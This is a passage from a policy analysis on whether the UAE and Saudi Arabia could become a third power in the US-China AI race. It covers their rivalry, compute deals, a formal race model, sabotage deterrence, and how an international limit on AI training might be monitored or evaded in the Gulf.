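The UAE has tied itself closely to the United States in exchange for better access. Saudi Arabia negotiates deal by deal and keeps more of its Chinese connections. It has also looked for other security partners, signing a mutual defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025 and forming a maritime defence coalition with 13 other countries in July 2026 (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia and 13 other countries establish Middle East maritime defense coalition*, 2026). These partnerships may help to deter an attack or keep shipping lanes open, but they are a poor substitute for American missile defence in protecting a data centre.

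To become a pole, a state would need the chips that the Emirati approach brings and the freedom that the Saudi approach preserves, and so far neither country has both.

### How deep the rivalry goes

On 2 January 2026, Saudi aircraft bombed UAE-backed forces in Yemen and killed 20 separatist fighters, according to BISI's *Saudi Arabia and UAE Rivalry*. The two states also back different sides in Syria and parts of the Horn of Africa. A month after the bombing, *From Quiet Competition to Open Rivalry* (Guzansky, 2026) described a deep rift behind the "façade" of Gulf unity. It attributed the rift to the states' different views of the threats they face and their competition for economic leadership.

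Much of that contest is over business. Saudi Arabia offers foreign companies incentives to put their regional headquarters in the kingdom, a direct challenge to Dubai. Gulf International Forum's *The Strategic Costs of Saudi-Emirati Competition* adds that both countries want to be the region's data centre hub. There are also signs of friction in finance. In July, Emirati executives said money sent from Saudi Arabia had been blocked or delayed since May without an official explanation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Reality of UAE-Saudi Tensions*.

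Steptoe nonetheless thinks the two governments are "far from an open schism", partly because the war has pushed them to present a united front. The Cairo Review likewise rejects the words "rift" and "breakdown" for a relationship that benefits both sides so much. A complete break is probably unlikely, but pooling computing power takes much more trust than avoiding one. The two governments can trade and coordinate on Iran while still refusing to store their most sensitive data in each other's data centers.

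So far the two states have bought their chips separately and pooled no computing power, although they have periodically cooperated on oil through OPEC, as *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out.

Bargaining together would be difficult even if relations were better. If both states agreed to suspend investment in the United States until Washington offered longer approvals, they might get a better deal, but whichever settled first would receive chips while the other waited. Waiting is expensive, so each would have reason to suspect the other of making a private deal. The UAE also has little to gain now from sharing the status it won in July, which gives G42 an advantage over Humain.

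### Soliman's integrated network

Soliman's plan to build national capacity first and connect it later allows for some of this. He thinks that waiting for a perfect regional consensus would waste time and that permanent fragmentation would waste money, as it has in Europe. Under his plan, the six Gulf states would align their regulations, link their power grids and recruit engineers from Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Iraq. A formal agreement with Washington would cover the whole bloc.

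The six states have good reason to share electricity. Together they generated about 756 terawatt-hours in 2023, by Soliman's figures. The full Emirati campus would strain the UAE's own grid, but it would need only 6% of the region's output. The existing link between the grids is far too small, however, so most of the benefit would come only after new power lines are built.

Sharing computing power would improve security less than it seems. The same war damaged Amazon's cloud regions in both the UAE and Bahrain, and a Gulf-wide network would have the same weakness unless some of its sites were much farther from Iran. Saudi Arabia would be a useful partner for the UAE because it could offer land near the Red Sea, more than 1,000 kilometres from Iran. Iran's longer-range missiles and those of the Houthis can still reach that coast, so data centres in Europe would be safer.

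Soliman published the plan in December 2025, weeks before the Saudi strikes in Yemen and two months before the war. The war strengthened the argument for cooperation, but since then the two states have mostly made separate deals. His sequence also makes a merger politically harder than it would have been at the start, because by the time each state has finished its own data centres, it will have a national champion to protect, long contracts with tenants and its own terms with Washington.

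American export rules would limit the network too. G42 can rent computing time to Saudi customers, but it cannot send its advanced chips to Humain in Riyadh without a licence. A joint purchasing company would need Washington to approve it or put it on the list.

American cloud companies could probably connect the region sooner than the two governments could. They already operate in several Gulf states and know how to move customers' work between them. Such a network would give the Gulf more reliable computing and might well satisfy Soliman, who wants it aligned with American firms. But it would leave the companies, and the American government that regulates them, in charge of the connections between the two states.

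## What a third power would do to the race between the United States and China

A third power could compete in the AI race between the United States and China, supply computing power to one side, or become a state whose consent both countries need before they can slow down together. The UAE is already becoming a supplier to the American side, but its laboratories are too far behind to compete seriously. The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development, so neither Gulf state has had an agreement to block or support.

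| Role | Speed | Safety | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racer | Little effect unless it is near the front | Worse if it comes close behind the leader | Any limit needs another signature |
| Supplier | Its customer gains days or weeks | Depends on whether the leader or the follower gets the compute | The host can interrupt work, but Washington controls the chips |
| Broker or hold-out | No direct effect | Better if it helps with inspections, worse if it shelters banned work | Strongest when both leaders want an agreement |

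### A third racer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop a very powerful AI. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

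A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' abilities can differ by at most μ, so a larger μ makes ability matter more compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot when μ is 1 and much less when μ is 4.

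The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain if it alone changed its safety level. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Only its own ability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], or (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] once μ reaches en − e + 1 |
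| Everybody's ability | Δ/e for the leader, where Δ is its lead over the second team | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] once μ exceeds e |

Safety cannot go above 1, so in the first row, if μ is at least en, the teams are completely safe and the risk is zero.

The first row is the easiest to derive. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also raises the chance of a disaster by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). Adding teams makes each one less careful because each is less likely to win, and its carelessness can cause a disaster only if it does.

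Here are the results for two and three teams when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, three teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 63% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

A third team usually raises the risk, particularly when cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning. It can lower the risk when μ is high and each team knows only its own ability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against two opponents than against one. At this level of enmity, a third team starts to lower the risk once μ passes about 2.7.

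These figures assume that the newcomer is as good as the others on average, which no Gulf laboratory is. The case in which every team's ability is known is more useful here, because only the gap in ability between the top two teams, Δ, matters. To win, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by Δ, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it, where s is the leader's level of safety. Letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gives up if the leader keeps s at or below Δ/e.

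Suppose the United States has an ability of 0.9 and China 0.7, with enmity still at 0.5. The American lead is 0.2, so the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. A Gulf team with an ability of 0.3 does not change this risk, however much it spends. If its ability reached 0.8, the American lead would shrink to 0.1 and the risk would rise to 80%. K2 Horizon is probably at least ten months behind on difficult science, so for now the Gulf's ability looks closer to 0.3 than to 0.8.

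The risk also depends on how much the newcomer would mind the leader winning. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but if enmity varies, the follower with the lowest Δ/e determines the leader's safety. A Gulf team at 0.8 that hardly minded an American victory, with an enmity of 0.1, would have a Δ/e of 1. China's would still be 0.4, so the risk would stay at 60%. A close but friendly competitor may therefore do little harm. An independent Gulf could also be friendly, but Washington would have less reason to count on it.

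The real race also has more than two teams, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies compete with one another. In the first row of the model, with μ = 1, a third team raises the risk by 33 percentage points, but a seventh raises it by only about 5, from 67% to 71%. For anyone worried about crowding, the existing competitors are probably a bigger concern than a Gulf one.

These percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a model of a single race with one winner, in which the teams cannot make agreements. Its premise that there is a race may also be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything). On that view, the United States risks goading China into a race that could lead to a US defeat, nuclear war,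 or AI itself "winning". A Gulf government that announced its own bid for superintelligence might add to the pressure on Beijing long before that government had a competitive AI model.

### Lending computing power to one side

A supplier matters if it lets its customer reach a given amount of computing power sooner. If a country's capacity grows g-fold each year and a supplier adds a fraction k to it, the country is ahead of where it would have been by

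t = ln(1 + k) / ln(g) years

Suppose that in 2028 the United States has 50 gigawatts of AI compute, as the AI Futures Project expects, that China still has a fifth as much, and that both grow 2.5-fold a year. A finished 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE would add about eight days' worth of growth to the US total. If the same American chips were rented to Chinese companies, they would add more than five weeks' worth to China's. This helps explain why Washington cares so much about who rents the chips.

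Even the estimate of eight days may be too high. If Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand, the chips in Abu Dhabi would otherwise have gone to Texas or Wisconsin, and the Gulf adds nothing to the American total. It adds to that total only if the shortage is of electricity or money. But the benefit could be larger than the average suggests if a company used the whole site for one important training run.

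The effect on safety depends on who gets the help. In the example above, raising the leader from 0.9 to 1.0 would widen its lead and cut the risk from 60% to 40%, while raising China from 0.7 to 0.8 would increase the risk to 80%. By this reasoning, it is safer for the Gulf to supply only the United States than to supply both countries. But in the model, the leader always uses part of a longer lead to take precautions. OpenAI would be less likely to do that if Anthropic were a few weeks behind it, however far behind China was.

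A supplier also depends on how the winner treats it after the race. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls it a "Vassal's Wager" when a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that its patron wins. For the wager to succeed, the patron must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the patron later violated its sovereignty. This argument assumes that AI progress gives the winner a decisive advantage. If progress levels off earlier, the wager looks more like an ordinary alliance.

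Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, describes a milder possible future in which middle powers commit fully to one superpower's AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The UAE has partly made such a commitment, though its access is not guaranteed.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that middle powers could keep some leverage by building factories, robots, solar panels, batteries and semiconductors, since powerful AI will need them. It does not recommend that they build their own frontier AI, because catching up with the United States seems very hard. Abu Dhabi's solar plants fit this advice better than its AI models do.

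Forethought also mentions the stranger idea of putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. Presumably, this would make it harder for a leader to break a promise to its allies. Data centres in the Gulf are already exposed, but mostly to Iran, which has made no such bargain.

### Two against one

Scholars of international relations debated three-power systems long before AI. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is the most stable, because each knows who its opponent is and neither depends much on allies. He considered three powers unstable because any two could gang up on the third, divide what it had, and return the system to two.

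Randall Schweller's *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) treats the world before the Second World War as having three poles: the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany. Schweller counts a state as a pole only if it has more than half the strength of the strongest state. How three poles behave depends on their relative sizes and on whether each wants to keep or overturn the existing order, so some three-power systems are much more dangerous than others. R. Harrison Wagner disagreed with Waltz more directly, arguing in a 1986 game-theory paper that three is, in one sense, the most stable number of poles.

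In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow explained why the weakest of three powers can do surprisingly well. If their strengths are 5, 4 and 3, no one can dominate alone and any two can outweigh the third. The strongest and the middle power each prefer the weakest as a partner because it will expect the smallest share. But if the strengths are 5, 2 and 1, the strongest can ignore any alliance against it. The weakest can tip the balance only if its strength is greater than the difference between the other two.

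The Gulf fails this test by a wide margin on compute. The United States has roughly 75% of frontier compute and China has 15%, a gap of 60 percentage points, while a finished Stargate UAE would account for about 1.5% of the world total. Even combined, China and every other country would have only a third as much compute as the United States. China would fall short of Schweller's threshold if compute were the only measure. It matters as much as it does because it also has its own chip industry, a large army, and models much closer to the American ones than its share of compute would suggest. A small third party could matter if the two leaders were nearly level in the things that decide the race.

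Caplow's theory of coalitions assumes that a partner keeps its strength when it changes sides, but the Gulf's strength depends partly on American chips. If Abu Dhabi switched to China, it would lose its supply of those chips and keep its money, land and electricity. China already has plenty of electricity and is short of advanced chips, so the Gulf would not be bringing what China lacks. The Gulf's assets suit the United States better, which makes a threat to switch to China less convincing.

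The analogy works better for the danger Waltz described. Washington and Beijing could agree on terms that suited them both and impose them on everyone else. They have already discussed the Gulf's affairs without Gulf states taking part. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that after the September summit, both governments said no country should charge a toll on international waterways, a reference to the Strait of Hormuz. The UAE probably welcomed that statement, but it might like other joint decisions less.

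### Sabotage with a third party

Countries might slow a race by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that a state would fear for its survival if a rival approached superintelligence, whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. The state would therefore disable the rival's project, and both sides would hold back because they expected this. Delaney's review of the argument, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that the methods range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

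*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation that also includes poisoning a rival's models. Such a system is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. A Gulf pole would struggle to do either. The United States can already see much of what happens in G42's clusters, and Iran has shown that the region's data centres are easy to damage. Neither Gulf state could do much to a training run in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia, so the Gulf would be a target with little ability to deter attacks.

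The UAE has an unusual power over the American AI projects it hosts. It controls the electricity supply to Stargate UAE and could stop an American training run there in minutes, without a cyberattack. This gives Abu Dhabi some influence over the work done there, but the Americans can protect themselves by doing their most important training in the United States.

China might be tempted to attack American AI projects in Abu Dhabi, because that would be less provocative than an attack on American soil and might seem like a way to send a warning without starting a major war. Having this option could be stabilising, since it gives China an alternative to attacking the United States itself, but it also makes a first strike easier to contemplate. The United States would have to decide how to respond to an attack on American property in an allied country, next to a base with American troops.

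A third party also makes it harder to know whom to blame for a failure. When two countries threaten each other's projects, the owner of a failed project has an obvious suspect. If a training run failed in Abu Dhabi, investigators would have to consider China, Iran and an ordinary fault, and an embarrassed host might not want to share everything it found.

The UAE's plans to bury some of its data centres could make deterrence less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as an alternative to racing, since it slows both sides. But it warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the only threat left would be ballistic missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Putting data centres under concrete and mountains is a sensible defence against Iranian drones, but it also rules out some of the smaller attacks that a rival might otherwise choose.

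Visibility, too, has both benefits and risks. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a laggard that can clearly see the leader pulling away is more likely to attack, because it knows its position will get worse. Similarly, the teams in Armstrong's model are never safer than when they know nothing about anybody's ability. Monitoring helps most when the parties have also agreed on what they will do, or stop doing, in response to what they learn.

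### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China are talking about AI risks but have not agreed to slow down. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

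On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that their dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the main result, an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader deal on AI safety, but the next day Bessent gave details only of the military part. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to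 EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips remain a source of conflict. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. The UAE and Qatar had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the restriction. The Gulf states therefore entered the autumn's diplomacy as American partners, and Trump and Xi discussed AI without them. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

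### If the two leaders agreed to a limit

Suppose they eventually went further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The four researchers, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, accept that the political will for it does not exist. Its main limits are these:

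- A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
- Approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
- A lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models.
- Monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.
- Restrictions on research that would advance AI towards superintelligence.

The treaty's limits would affect Emirati laboratories as well as American and Chinese ones. Falcon 180B, K2-V2 and the K2 Horizon flagship each took between 2 × 10²⁴ and just over 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have banned all three. Smaller K2 Horizon models would need approval. The flagship's final fine-tuning, on 330 billion tokens, took roughly 5 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb, so the Emirati laboratory could still adapt models at that scale, with inspectors watching.

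#### Would American law be enough?

American law could apply an agreement's limits to much of the Gulf's compute even if no Gulf state signed it. Congress could forbid American companies to exceed the limits anywhere in the world, which would bind OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE. The Commerce Department could make compliance a condition of receiving more chips, which would put heavy pressure on G42 and Humain.

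This would leave some gaps. A non-American researcher in Abu Dhabi could keep working on better training methods, and a laboratory could keep using its existing chips. China might not be satisfied, because it would be relying on the American government to police data centres full of American chips in a country friendly to the United States. It would probably want its own inspectors, who could enter only with the UAE's permission.

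To solve this, Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which each party must prevent banned work "within their borders and jurisdictions", and states that do not sign may not own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would thus have to sign to keep their data centres, and as clients they would have little choice. An independent pole with its own chips could refuse, and the United States and China would then have to persuade it, sanction it or attack its facilities.

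Gulf governments would have reasons to dislike such a treaty. A ban on training larger models would probably reduce the value of MGX's stake in Anthropic. The data centres could keep earning money, since the treaty allows the use of existing AI, but fewer companies would want to build new ones. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. The two Gulf states might be among the easier ones to convince, because they have no realistic chance of building superintelligence first and a great deal to lose if somebody else did.

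#### Could the Gulf shelter banned work?

A Gulf state cut off from American chips would soon fall behind in a race. Under a limit on AI development, the ageing chips it already had would be a serious problem, because the leaders would no longer be getting further ahead. At 35% of their top speed, a thousand H100s could carry out 10²⁴ operations in about 33 days. The first phase of Stargate UAE could do it in just over three hours.

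Better methods would also make those chips more useful each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a hidden cluster could do what had once taken nine times as many operations. They therefore want to restrict research as well as training. They estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

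Hiding the work in the Gulf would be difficult at present. Washington has records of the chips it has approved, large data centres show up on satellite images, and the UAE relies on the United States for missile defence. Any determined state, in the Gulf or elsewhere, could still conceal a thousand chips in a warehouse.

A limit on automated AI research, in which AI agents do much of the work of designing their successors, would be harder to enforce than a limit on training, because running an existing model as a research agent can look like any other use from outside a data centre. Scher and colleagues write that controls on running models would need more invasive measures than their treaty contains. A company could try to evade the limit by renting ordinary cloud capacity in the Gulf, so inspectors would have to know what customers were doing as well as where the chips were.

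The main proposals of 2026 are much more modest than a ban. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking Washington to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for American laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

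A Gulf laboratory ten months behind could not catch up during an American pause of two or three months. The more realistic danger is that an American company would move the next stage of its research to Abu Dhabi during the pause. Lawmakers could prevent this fairly easily by applying the rule to the company wherever its computers are. A short American pause could therefore work without a signed agreement from Gulf governments, but their cooperation would become more important the longer the pause lasted and the more countries it covered.

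### Mediator or host for inspectors

More hopefully, a third power could make it easier for the United States and China to reach an agreement. The UAE has arranged prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, and Saudi Arabia hosted talks between American and Russian officials in 2025. Both governments do a lot of business with China and the United States, and they could pass messages between the two, pay for technical work or provide a place to meet.

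A Gulf state might also host inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, is based in neutral Austria. The body that verifies the destruction of chemical weapons is in the Netherlands, a NATO member, so a host does not have to be neutral. But because a host must let people in and keep them safe, a city under missile attack would be a poor choice until the war with Iran is over.

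Hosting a shared data centre would be more ambitious. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might one day lift their restrictions if, among other things, there were a globally monitored AI development project. Such a project could start in the Gulf, where American and Chinese inspectors could monitor the same machines without entering each other's countries. The two governments would still have to verify what happened inside the United States and China, where at least 90% of their compute is likely to be.

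China has reasons to doubt that the UAE would be impartial, because the UAE belongs to Pax Silica and has promised Washington a view into G42's data centres. Saudi Arabia has kept more of its Chinese suppliers and might be easier for Beijing to accept, but as a test site it would offer less computing power.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht is sceptical that middle powers can influence the United States or China at all. Leicht sees no way that the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, and describes a proposal for middle powers to threaten an ally with sabotage as honest about how much force that would take. This objection is convincing for coercion but applies less to mediation, since a mediator can help only after both sides have decided that they want an agreement.

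G42's monitoring system could be a smaller first step. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and steps to build confidence. Engineers could use a cluster in Abu Dhabi to test whether an outsider can tell a large training run from ordinary use without reading customers' data, which American officials will want to know anyway. If the method worked, American officials could show it to their Chinese counterparts through the new dialogue, though letting Chinese inspectors try it on American chips would need approval from both Washington and Abu Dhabi.
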